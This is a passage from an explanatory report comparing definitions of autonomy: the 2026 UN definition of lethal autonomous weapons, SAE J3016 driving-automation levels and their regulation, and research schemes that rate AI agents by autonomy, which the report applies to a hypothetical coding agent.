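| What the system consists of | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| What it can do | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | The same | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
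| Lethality | Not in the main sentence | Not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| The person's absence | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human operating the system" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the word "identify" was already contentious in December, when the chair had just put it back. Some participants feared that it would narrow the category by requiring a weapon to do three things by itself instead of two. A government could then argue that the Harpy's crew had done the identifying when they entered the radar signals. To block this argument, the chair added a subparagraph stating that a weapon still counts even if a person has set the parameters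 of its targets. A few observers thought the addition didn't go far enough.

Delegations disagreed more about lethality in the final week. The UN's automatic transcripts of the meetings are unofficial and contain obvious errors, but they show roughly what each country wanted. On 31 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea proposed adding lethal force to the main sentence because the group's mandate was about lethal weapons. Panama objected that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. New Zealand was cautious and said that the word, if added, should refer to what the weapon could do, not to the result of each use.

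The adopted sentence mentions loss of life, as South Korea wanted, but the chair's explanation follows New Zealand's suggestion. A gun turret that can kill is in the category even when its owner uses it only to disable empty vehicles. A jammer that can only cut a drone's radio link would probably fall outside it.

### Parts of a network

The chair told delegations that changing "functionally integrated" to "operating together" did not alter the meaning, but Sari doubts it. Under the old wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station is not part of the weapon system under the old wording, because the battery can fire without the data, but it might be said to operate together with the battery.

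In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may check it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. The combination can change from one target to the next. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to tell in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon. This could have legal consequences, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the countries that have joined it to check whether new weapons are lawful. On a literal reading, they might have to review sensors and software that are not weapons, merely because these could contribute to an autonomous attack.

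The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) read an earlier draft as leaving out AI decision-support systems, which help people choose targets and which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The adopted text probably still leaves out a program that suggests targets to an officer who decides on each attack, because a person intervenes before the strike. The same program becomes part of an autonomous weapon if it sends its list straight to a drone that attacks without further approval, because the two are then plainly operating together.

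### Capability instead of purpose

On the last day of the talks, before the group adopted the definition, the chair read out the understandings behind it. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern the rest of the sentence, including the part about loss of life. A system's intended purpose and main function make no difference. The group had not taken up proposals to base the definition on either one. Ireland had warned earlier in the week that wording about design would create a loophole.

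A manufacturer therefore can't take a weapon out of the category by describing it as a reconnaissance drone that carries explosives. An army can't do so by promising to keep an operator in charge, although it might be able to under the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which relies on intended use. The ship defences that navies are concerned about are in the category if they have an automatic mode that can kill, even if the crew rarely switch it on.

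It is less clear how much work it can take to enable a capability before a weapon no longer counts as having it, and the chair's explanation doesn't set a limit. A drone with a target-selection mode that its operator can turn on from a menu is surely capable of selecting targets. A drone that would first need a software update from the manufacturer is a harder case, and one that would need a new sensor is harder still.

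The chair's interpretation also has less authority than the text. He invited comments after giving it, and only Turkey spoke. Its representative began by saying that she would not discuss paragraph 25. Silence late on the last day of a three-year negotiation is some evidence of agreement, but a government that dislikes the interpretation could later argue that it never accepted it.

### When a person has chosen the targets

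Subparagraph A of the definition has two sentences, which Spain described as a compromise between two camps. The first keeps a weapon in the category even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. Otherwise the category would be almost empty, since somebody always decides in general terms what a weapon should attack. The second can exclude a weapon if people have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets".

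The chair explained the difference in the same statement. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets, within which the system decides what to attack, is not a specific group. This is close to the American directive's distinction between a particular formation of tanks and a model of tank.

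If a Harpy's crew send it to attack any air-defence radar of a certain type in a valley, they have described a class of targets, so the drone is in the category. If they send it against the three radars of one battery, which a reconnaissance aircraft photographed that morning, they have chosen a group of targets, and the second sentence may exclude the drone.

But the Harpy is the same machine on both missions, and on both it can pick radars that nobody has chosen. If capability alone decides what counts, the second sentence excludes only weapons that cannot attack anything outside the chosen group. If the sentence does exclude the Harpy on the second mission, the category depends partly on how people use a weapon. The chair said that the two sentences should be read together and consistently, but that doesn't settle which reading is right.

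On 31 August several delegations had already called the second sentence a problem. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes more outdated the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, as when a drone swarm must search for scattered tanks. Brazil proposed linking the sentence to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Germany thought this might help those who feared that excluding fire-and-forget missiles would make the definition too narrow. The chair's explanation of what counts as a specific group sets no limit on how old the identification can be.

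Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets", a change the ICRC had suggested. Bangladesh explained that the reordering would mean a person had chosen each target in the group. An officer who sees a convoy of twelve trucks on a screen and orders an attack on it has chosen a specific group, even without looking closely at every truck. To choose a group of specific targets, the officer would have to pick out each truck, and would be more likely to notice if one was an ambulance. South Korea and the chair thought the extra precision was redundant, and the chair kept his word order in the version he explained on the last evening.

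### Human judgement and control

The December draft prohibited a weapon that meets the definition only if nobody could use it lawfully, or if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. For the rest, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgment", the term in American policy, with "control", the term many other governments wanted, and lets the amount of each depend on the circumstances.

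The draft did, however, list measures that states should take, several of them specific enough for an inspector to check. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. They should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. A responsible chain of command should operate it, and a person should assess the legal obligations. According to Acheson, some observers still wanted an explicit rule that people must always keep control over the critical functions. Others worried about the word "significantly", which seems to let a weapon make smaller changes to its own mission.

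The chair presented the adopted report at a preparatory meeting the following week. He spoke of a requirement of control and human judgment, with measures for exercising it, but did not use the words "context-appropriate". The transcript, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also shows that Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

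In the December draft, one of these had been a rule under which states "shall refrain" from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might weaken states' existing duties. He deleted the paragraph and left the matter for future negotiations. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made, but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

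Over these nine months, governments conceded more on what states must do about autonomous weapons than on which weapons count as autonomous. A government can accept a broad definition more easily when few obligations follow from it. Britain and China both welcomed the report. Doing so did not change either country's national doctrine, but their diplomats allowed a definition that covers the Harpy, which their own definitions had left out.

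### Turkey's reservations

Turkey, whose arms industry makes the Kargu-2 attack drone, recorded its reservations on the last evening, before the report was final. It said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and was not a step towards a binding treaty. It read "must" in the text as restating duties that each country already had. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this reading its legal reviews of new weapons would follow its own obligations and not Article 36 of that protocol.

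Turkey called the definition in paragraph 25 descriptive and open to later revision, which the subparagraphs already allow. Its comments on control went further. Turkey read the references to control and human judgment as setting no new standard and not requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood one paragraph to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. Few people would object to a drone steering itself around a hill, but "self-protection" could include firing on whatever threatens it.

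Turkey added that nothing in the report should require countries to share source code or training data. If weapons are classified by what they can do, outsiders may have trouble classifying one without its code or training data, unless they can obtain and test it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The text has political weight because it was agreed by consensus. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the Convention's 128 states parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use. In practice, consensus means only that no party objected, so it doesn't show that all 128 governments actively support the elements. The group recommended that the treaty's Review Conference, due in November, endorse the elements and decide how to continue the work.

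Austria wanted the conference to open negotiations on a new protocol, and argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that each state should choose its own methods of human control, and that the group should remain a forum for discussion. When the conference opened on 16 November, a dispute with Russia over the rights of observers delayed the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), which was not enough under the consensus rule.

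On 20 November the conference extended the group's drafting work until 2028. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says governments could not agree to start negotiating a protocol. They left it to the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding.

The new mandate says "elaborate" where the old one said "further consider and formulate". In everyday English this suggests adding detail to the September text, but in UN practice it can mean drafting a treaty. In 2019, for example, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. Supporters of a treaty can read the verb as permission to write one, while opponents can point out that the conference did not agree to negotiate. The group can still amend paragraph 25, and no government has to do anything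 about a weapon merely because the weapon fits its description.

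## How have the levels of driving automation been rewritten, and who assigns them?

Carmakers give each driving system a level from 0 to 5, according to how they designed it to share the driving with a person. This is almost the opposite of the definition adopted in Geneva, which covers a weapon because of what it can do, whatever its maker intended. The driving levels come from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aircraft industries. SAE has revised J3016 four times since 2014, most recently in September 2026, and has kept the same six numbers throughout.

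### Five levels, then six

The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its own scale of five levels in May 2013. At Level 1 a car automated one control function, and at Level 2 it automated at least two that worked together. At Level 3, "limited self-driving automation", the driver could stop watching the road but had to be available to take over, with enough warning to do so comfortably. At Level 4, "full self-driving automation", the car drove whole trips itself, with or without anyone inside.

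SAE's committee took most of its scheme from a third scale, by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, and added a level at the top. NHTSA's Level 4 would have covered both a shuttle that could drive itself only around a campus and a car that could drive itself anywhere. SAE put the shuttle at Level 4 and the car at Level 5. NHTSA replaced its own scale with SAE's in September 2016.

### The driving task, the fallback and the operating conditions

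SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the fourth edition of J3016, uses three terms to determine a system's level. One is the "dynamic driving task", which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing a destination and departure time. Watching for and responding to objects and events counts as a separate part of the task, and a system that cannot do all of that part is at Level 2 or below.

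The "fallback" is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design. A person may carry on driving, or either the person or the system may bring the car to a safe stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. The "operational design domain" is the set of conditions the maker designed the system for, such as motorways in dry weather or one district of a city at low speed.

| SAE level, with its 2021 name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions | Nearest NHTSA level, 2013 |
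|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | 0 |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited | 1 |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | 2 |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited | 3 |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited | 4 |
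| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could manage | 4 |

A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels. A driver might use Level 1 cruise control on a country road, a Level 3 feature in a motorway traffic jam and Level 4 valet parking at the end of the trip.

SAE says the level numbers are only names and do not rank the systems. In its example, airport shuttles that run on a closed track have been at Level 4 for decades because nobody on board needs to do anything, while a Level 3 car that copes with rain and mixed traffic on open roads is much harder to build. The committee acknowledges that how person and machine share the work is separate from the conditions the system can handle, and that J3016 "collapses these two axes" into a single set of levels for simplicity.

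### What each edition changed

The first edition of SAE International's levels of driving automation (2014) was an information report that gave detailed definitions for only the top three levels. *Automated driving*, SAE's summary chart of that edition, divided the levels by who monitors the surroundings, with a human driver doing so up to Level 2 and the system from Level 3.

SAE International's *J3016* (2016) defined all six levels in detail. Its introduction describes the revisions as substantial, but the edition kept the original names, numbers and functional distinctions. By then the scope also contained a rule, repeated in every later edition, that a person's role is the one the system's design expects, and "not necessarily" what the person actually does. In the scope's example, a driver who has switched on adaptive cruise control and stopped looking at the road still has the role of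 driver "even while s/he is neglecting it".

In 2018 SAE International's committee made two small edits to the scope, both of which suited cars with nobody at the wheel. It replaced "driver" with a human "user" in the list of main actors, and it added the fallback to the roles that define a level.

SAE wrote the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). SAE Update (2021), the association's member magazine, listed among the main changes a new collective name for Levels 1 and 2, "driver support", a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4, and terms for people who help a car remotely. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's magazines, that the committee wanted a "very bright line" between the levels where a person is driving and those where the system is. The 2014 chart had already drawn that line in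 the same place. But the term "partial automation" had led buyers to think about how much the car did, and "driver support" makes it clearer that they are still driving.

The September 2026 edition goes further in the same direction. The table compares each level's short label from 2021 with its new one, paraphrased from SAE International's 2026 scope.

| Level | 2021 label | 2026 label, paraphrased |
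|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver assistance | Support for steering or speed, under continual supervision by the driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Support for steering and speed, under continual supervision by the driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Automated driving in defined conditions; a person must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | High driving automation | Automated driving in defined conditions; nobody needs to drive to reduce risk |
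| 5 | Full driving automation | Automated driving in all conditions in which people can drive |

The label for Level 2 no longer includes the word "automation", and the labels for Levels 1 and 2 now include what the driver has to do. The committee warns that the labels are descriptions, not the definitions. The 2026 scope still ties each role to the design of the system and still includes the example of an inattentive driver using cruise control.

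### The line between Levels 3 and 4

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must respond to a request from the system. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds afterward. At Level 4, nobody has to respond, because the system can always reach a safe stop by itself.

Many Level 3 systems can also stop safely on their own in some places, which made the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 hard to explain. Wendling's example is a car that senses a failure and pulls onto the hard shoulder. If the same failure happens on a bridge with no shoulder, the car may need the person to take over. It is therefore at Level 3, even if it could manage alone on almost every other stretch of road. SAE does not allow calling such a system a "partial" Level 4 or giving it a fractional level such as 3.8.

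This strictness makes sense for a person deciding whether to sleep on the way home. A system that can stop itself safely in 95% of places still needs somebody awake for the other 5%, and the person can't know in advance where a failure will happen. The drawback is that Level 3 covers a very wide range, from a system that needs help at every roadworks to one that almost never does.

The 2021 edition also allowed for a Level 3 car with nobody in it. In earlier editions, a vehicle designed to run without a driver on board could only be Level 4 or 5. Such a vehicle is now Level 3 if it depends on someone elsewhere being ready to take over the driving by radio link.

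### The maker assigns the level

Under J3016, the manufacturer chooses a feature's level, sets its operating conditions and defines its proper use. The committee relies on the manufacturer's statement instead of measurement because nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level. The flow chart for assigning levels includes a similar warning that observation alone cannot answer its questions.

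Under the 2021 edition, a Level 5 system stays at Level 5 even if it meets one road it can't handle. A person who falls asleep with a Level 3 system switched on still officially counts as the person ready to take over. A prototype that its maker intends to sell as a Level 4 system is already classed as Level 4 on the test track and on public roads, even though a test driver has to supervise it and may intervene every few minutes.

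A good argument for assigning levels this way is that drivers need to know their duties before they set off. If a level depended on performance, a driver might learn only after a crash that the system had been at Level 2. A test drive also can't show that a car will never need help.

The committee behind the standard accepts that outsiders may point out when a feature doesn't meet the definition of Level 4, for instance because it sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback. Wendling expected lawyers and competitors to enforce the definitions. In her view, a company that promised Level 3 but delivered a system that warned drivers after two seconds of inattention would face serious liability, and competitors would probably call it out.

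But these pressures all discourage makers from claiming too high a level. Competitors have little to complain about when a maker claims too low a level, and the maker may avoid duties that begin at Level 3.

### A car that crosses a city at Level 2

Suppose a car drives its owner across a city to work. It stops at red lights, turns across oncoming traffic, waits for pedestrians and parks. The owner watches the road the whole way but never touches the controls. A passenger would conclude that the car had done all the driving.

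Under J3016, the owner was driving and the feature is Level 2. It is above Level 1 because it controlled both steering and speed. But its maker designed it expecting it to sometimes miss something, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer's hand signal, and told the owner to watch for that. The owner was therefore responsible for part of the watching and responding, even if nothing like this happened in a year of commuting.

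Cars like this are now on sale. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz planned to give some drivers early access, from December 2026, to a feature that drives from point to point in selected California cities. The company calls it an advanced driver-assistance system, a term J3016 avoids as too broad because people also use it for warning lights and emergency brakes.

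If software updates reduce how often the owner has to intervene from once a week to once a year, the level doesn't change. This is reasonable if the remaining failures come without warning, because a Level 3 system has to detect its own limits and alert the person in time. A system that fails without an alert even once a year would be dangerous for someone reading a book. Wendling says that a car that does all the driving except when "sometimes it screws up" is not an automated driving system.

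Suppose the system is then improved so that it detects its limits and always gives ten seconds' warning. The maker could call it Level 3 and let the owner read while the car drives. If the maker left the instructions unchanged, the feature would stay at Level 2, because the person's role depends on both the design and the instructions. Each level sets only minimum capabilities, so there is no upper limit on what Level 2 software can do. The level changes when the maker decides to require less of the driver, which may happen before the software is good enough or years afterwards.

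### "Level 2+" and Full Self-Driving

To show buyers that their systems did more than keep a car in its lane, some makers of advanced Level 2 systems began to advertise "Level 2+", a category that J3016 does not contain. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that there was no such thing. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, reproduce advertising for "L2+" systems by the suppliers ZF and Mobileye, and argue that the plus sign suggests something close to Level 3. They also cite a 2019 finding that four of ten commercial vehicles used the word "pilot" in the names of Level 2 functions.

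SAE expects makers to explain a feature's limits in places such as the owner's manual. When Kim and colleagues examined manuals for Level 2 systems from brands including Tesla, Ford, BMW and Nissan, they found brand names and instructions but no levels. Buyers therefore learn about the levels mainly from news reports, advertisements and showrooms. SAE's own wording has not always been consistent. In its 2021 standard, SAE rejects "autonomous" and "self-driving" as confusing, but its article on the redesigned consumer chart, *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019), describes Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy".

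Tesla began selling an option called Full Self-Driving Capability in October 2016, a month after NHTSA dropped its scale, whose top level was "full self-driving automation". Buyers paid for features that Tesla had yet to deliver. In July 2020 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told a conference in Shanghai that the company was very close to Level 5.

Tesla described the product differently to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which required companies to get a permit before testing a system at Level 3 or above on public roads, and to report how often their test drivers took over. In letters from late 2020, Tesla's lawyers told the department that City Streets, the part of Full Self-Driving that handles junctions and traffic lights, was a Level 2 feature, and that they expected the final version to remain at Level 2. They said it might fail to recognise or handle road debris, emergency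 vehicles and construction zones, among other things. In March 2021, according to the department's notes of a call, a Tesla engineering director said that Musk's public predictions did not match engineering reality.

The letters were probably right under J3016, because the system needed a watchful driver. They also kept Tesla outside the permit scheme while customers tried out unfinished software on public roads.

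The department began a case against Tesla in July 2022 over its advertising, not its automation level. It argued that Tesla misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and with a passage on its website about trips that required no action from the person in the driver's seat. Tesla answered that it had always told drivers to supervise, that the department had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the Constitution protected its speech. In 2024, while the case was pending, Tesla renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

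An administrative law judge found Tesla's marketing deceptive, and in December 2025 the department adopted that finding. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The department first gave Tesla time to correct its marketing, and in February 2026 it announced that it would not suspend the licences, because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there.

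The case changed two names but not the classification. A buyer in 2026 gets a more accurate description of the product than a buyer in 2016 did, but nobody in the proceedings had to decide how well a system must drive before its maker can no longer call it driver support.

### China's rules on advertising

In late March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in China shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering, and three people died. At a meeting in mid-April, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for these systems, and to use the level number and the phrase "combined assisted driving" instead.

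California's department had to show that particular words misled people, which took more than three years. The Chinese ministry prescribed the words instead. Its approach is faster and easier to check, but it depends more on the level being right, since the number now appears in advertisements with official backing. The ministry also told carmakers to stop testing new driver-assistance software on customers and to get approval for significant updates. Those requirements affect what the car does, so a carmaker can't satisfy them by renaming a feature.

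### Britain's self-driving test

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary, rather than the maker, makes the final decision on whether a vehicle meets the Act's self-driving test and authorises it. A vehicle passes if its maker designed a feature intending the vehicle to be able to travel autonomously, and if the vehicle can do so "safely and legally". Travelling autonomously means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately.

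The test still considers design intent, but it also requires capability, which the manufacturer's claim alone does not establish. The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. If an authorised vehicle fails the test on the road, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Under J3016, by contrast, a Level 4 system keeps its level even if it repeatedly performs badly.

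The city car would fail the British test at launch because its owner has to watch the road. If the maker later wanted to let the owner read while the car drives, it would have to satisfy the government that the car was safe enough. A maker that never wants that change can stay outside the scheme, however good its software becomes, but the Act limits how it can market its cars. Ministers can reserve particular words for authorised vehicles, and it is an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether they need to pay attention. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

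### Counting systems in use before a crash

NHTSA can collect crash evidence without first deciding how to classify a system. In June 2021 it ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system or an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It has since amended the order, including the rules on which crashes are serious enough to report.

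The 30 seconds matter because a system may switch itself off when it can no longer handle the situation, or the driver may grab the wheel a second before the collision. A record of who was in control at impact would then show a human driver. If the city car's owner brakes hard two seconds before hitting a van, the system still counts as in use under the order.

This measures exercised autonomy, but only crudely. It shows that the system was on, but not whether the driver was watching or could have prevented the crash. The order also uses the level the maker assigns to decide which reporting rules apply, with wider reporting for automated driving systems than for Level 2. Counts from different companies are hard to compare because a maker whose cars automatically transmit crash data learns of many more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Without the distance driven with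 the system on, the counts also can't be converted into crash rates.

### What Waymo's remote staff decide

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, August 2026) uses them as the standard example of Level 4. The cars can request help from people in a control centre. A Waymo executive told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that these people give guidance and do not drive the cars. Under the 2021 edition of J3016, the classification depends on whether they guide the cars or drive them.

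Wendling illustrated the difference between remote driving and remote assistance with a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. If a person in the control centre steers it round with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car is at Level 3. If the person tells the car to pass and it does so by itself, that is remote assistance, and the car is at Level 4. She called this one of the thorniest issues the committee had dealt with, and an important one for companies planning driverless services in cities.

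In both cases, a person decides that the car should cross into the oncoming lane. They differ in who steers and watches for oncoming traffic during the manoeuvre. That difference is a sensible basis for classifying systems by driving skill and by what happens if the radio link fails, but a less obvious one for classifying them by who makes the decisions.

Another of SAE's examples fits the definition less well. A Level 4 car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. SAE lists recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, and here a person does it. The committee still treats the car as performing the whole task, apparently because the help is not given in real time, since the car had already stopped and could have waited.

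The assistant could be wrong, and the bag could be full of bricks. J3016 does not require the car to check the assistant's answer, and the car is at Level 4 whether or not it checks. Waymo has described its cars as treating advice from staff as one input among several while remaining in control. If so, its cars may reject some bad advice, but a car that asks because it can't identify an object is unlikely to recognize a wrong answer.

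To find out what remote staff decide, an investigator would need records of how often the cars send requests, what the requests are, how long the cars wait for an answer and how often they depart from the person's suggestion. A fleet whose staff mostly report road closures is quite different from one whose staff regularly judge whether it is safe to go, but both are at Level 4 if the cars steer themselves and can always stop safely when nobody answers.

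### The critics and SAE's defence

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, has argued that design intent gives companies a loophole. A company can test software that it hopes will one day drive alone, call it Level 2 because a person is supervising for now, and avoid the rules for testing automated cars. J3016 seems to prevent this by giving a prototype the level its maker intends for the finished product, but the evidence of that intention also comes from the maker. Tesla told California's regulator that the finished City Streets feature would be Level 2, while its chief executive was promising the public something much more capable.

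Koopman has proposed sorting vehicles into four modes instead: driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. The city car would fall under supervised automation, separate from a car that only keeps its lane, and a prototype with a trained test driver would fall under vehicle testing. A separate testing mode removes the incentive to choose a low level for a prototype, provided that someone other than the maker can decide whether a vehicle is still a prototype.

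In 2023 Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, suggested that the industry describe systems by what the driver's eyes and hands must do. Its categories are eyes-on and hands-on, eyes-on and hands-off, eyes-off and hands-off, and no driver. These are much easier to understand than "conditional driving automation", and they divide Level 2 by whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, a difference drivers notice. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. The maker still decides when drivers may look away. Advertising collected by Kim and colleagues shows that Mobileye was promoting "L2+" in 2024, a year after it proposed these categories.

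Kim and colleagues propose separating what a system can do, and where, from what the person must do. They also want a simpler set of modes for the public, such as manual driving, assisted driving, and supervised and unsupervised automation. Their evidence is thin, consisting of a three-hour workshop in 2023 with seven European experts and a reading of selected manuals and advertisements. Still, they make the useful observation for rule writers that policymakers talk about levels when explaining the technology to the public but tend to switch to specific features and requirements when drafting detailed regulations. They also concede that nobody has yet produced a clearly better scheme.

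SAE's supporters see the revisions as a strength. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), an SAE research report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 began by giving engineers common terms, then took in the roles of people, and later fleet operations and remote assistance centres. The introduction to SAE International's *J3016* (2018) similarly attributes its updates to lessons from discussions with stakeholders and from research projects in Europe and the United States. Wendling called the levels a convention that "could be other than it is", and pointed out that critics could not have these arguments without the vocabulary J3016 gave them.

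The history mostly supports this defence. The terms for remote help addressed a real question that arose with driverless fleets, and the 2026 labels describe drivers' duties more fully than the 2014 labels did. But the lessons have mainly improved how each role is described. From 2016 to 2026 the committee kept the rule that the design determines each role, even as Level 2 grew to include cars that can cross a city without the driver touching the wheel.

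## How do researchers sort AI agents by autonomy, and where do they disagree?

Carmakers share one set of autonomy levels, but researchers have proposed several for AI agents since 2023. These schemes can rate the same agent very differently because they measure different things. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a company's booking system. The agent edits files, runs commands on the company's server and emails the colleague who reported the fault. It asks for approval only before it deletes data. Across five of the main schemes, this agent's rating ranges from the third-lowest of six levels to "fully autonomous".

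### The user's role and the AI's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. They illustrate their five levels with an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and is always asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At the lowest level, the user plans the report while the agent suggests searches and summarises what the user finds. At the highest level, the agent does everything, and the user can only read a log or press an emergency off-switch.

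*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines autonomy levels by the AI's role rather than the person's. The paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks, and its autonomy levels accompany a scale of capability.

| Level | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) | The AI's role (Morris and colleagues) |
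|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent | Tool, for routine parts of a task |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the work and can take over | Consultant, with a substantial role when a person calls on it |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives feedback while the agent leads | Collaborator, on equal terms with the person |
| 4 | Approver, who signs off on important actions and clears obstacles | Expert, which leads while the person guides it or does smaller parts |
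| 5 | Observer, who can only watch and switch it off | Agent, fully autonomous |

Feng and colleagues would place the coding agent at Level 4, where the user is an approver who can choose in advance which actions need their consent, as the programmer has done with deletions. The agent's access to email and the server does not affect its level, because Feng and colleagues treat the range of actions an agent can take as a separate property, which they call agency. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it can still be highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised.

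It is also at Level 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale, because it leads the work and the programmer guides it. But their table lists programming with a code-generating model as an example of Level 2. In 2023, a programmer typically asked such a model for a piece of code and then decided what to do with it. Coding tools have since moved up two levels, though the scale has not changed.

### Four scores for one agent

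*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels of J3016. Its autonomy scale runs from A.0, where a system acts only as a person dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight. The coding agent fits A.3, which covers systems that do most tasks alone but rely on a person for "critical determinations".

They add three more scores out of five. Goal complexity rises from one simple goal to goals the agent generates itself, and generality rises from one task to every cognitive task a person can do. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. An agent that only observes scores 0. Every other score in the published grid equals the agent's impact (1 for minor, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) plus its environment (1 for simulated, 2 for human-mediated,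 3 for physical), minus 1. A system with full control of a simulated world scores 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, the same as a robot with a minor effect on the physical world.

The first four rows below are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scores. The last applies their definitions to the coding agent.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
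| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo robotaxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

AlphaGo and the coding agent have the same autonomy score, but only the coding agent can take down a booking system. The efficacy score reflects this difference, though the coding agent does not fit its categories well. A company's server is not a simulation, nor is it physical in the paper's sense of tangible objects. It is also not a mediated environment as the paper defines one, because the agent changes it without a human intermediary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same difficulty with Claude and gave it an efficacy score of 3, explaining that it worked mainly through people but could also act more directly. They accept that the grid needs refinement, perhaps by adding the speed of an action or whether anyone can reverse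 it.

### Knowing when to hand back control

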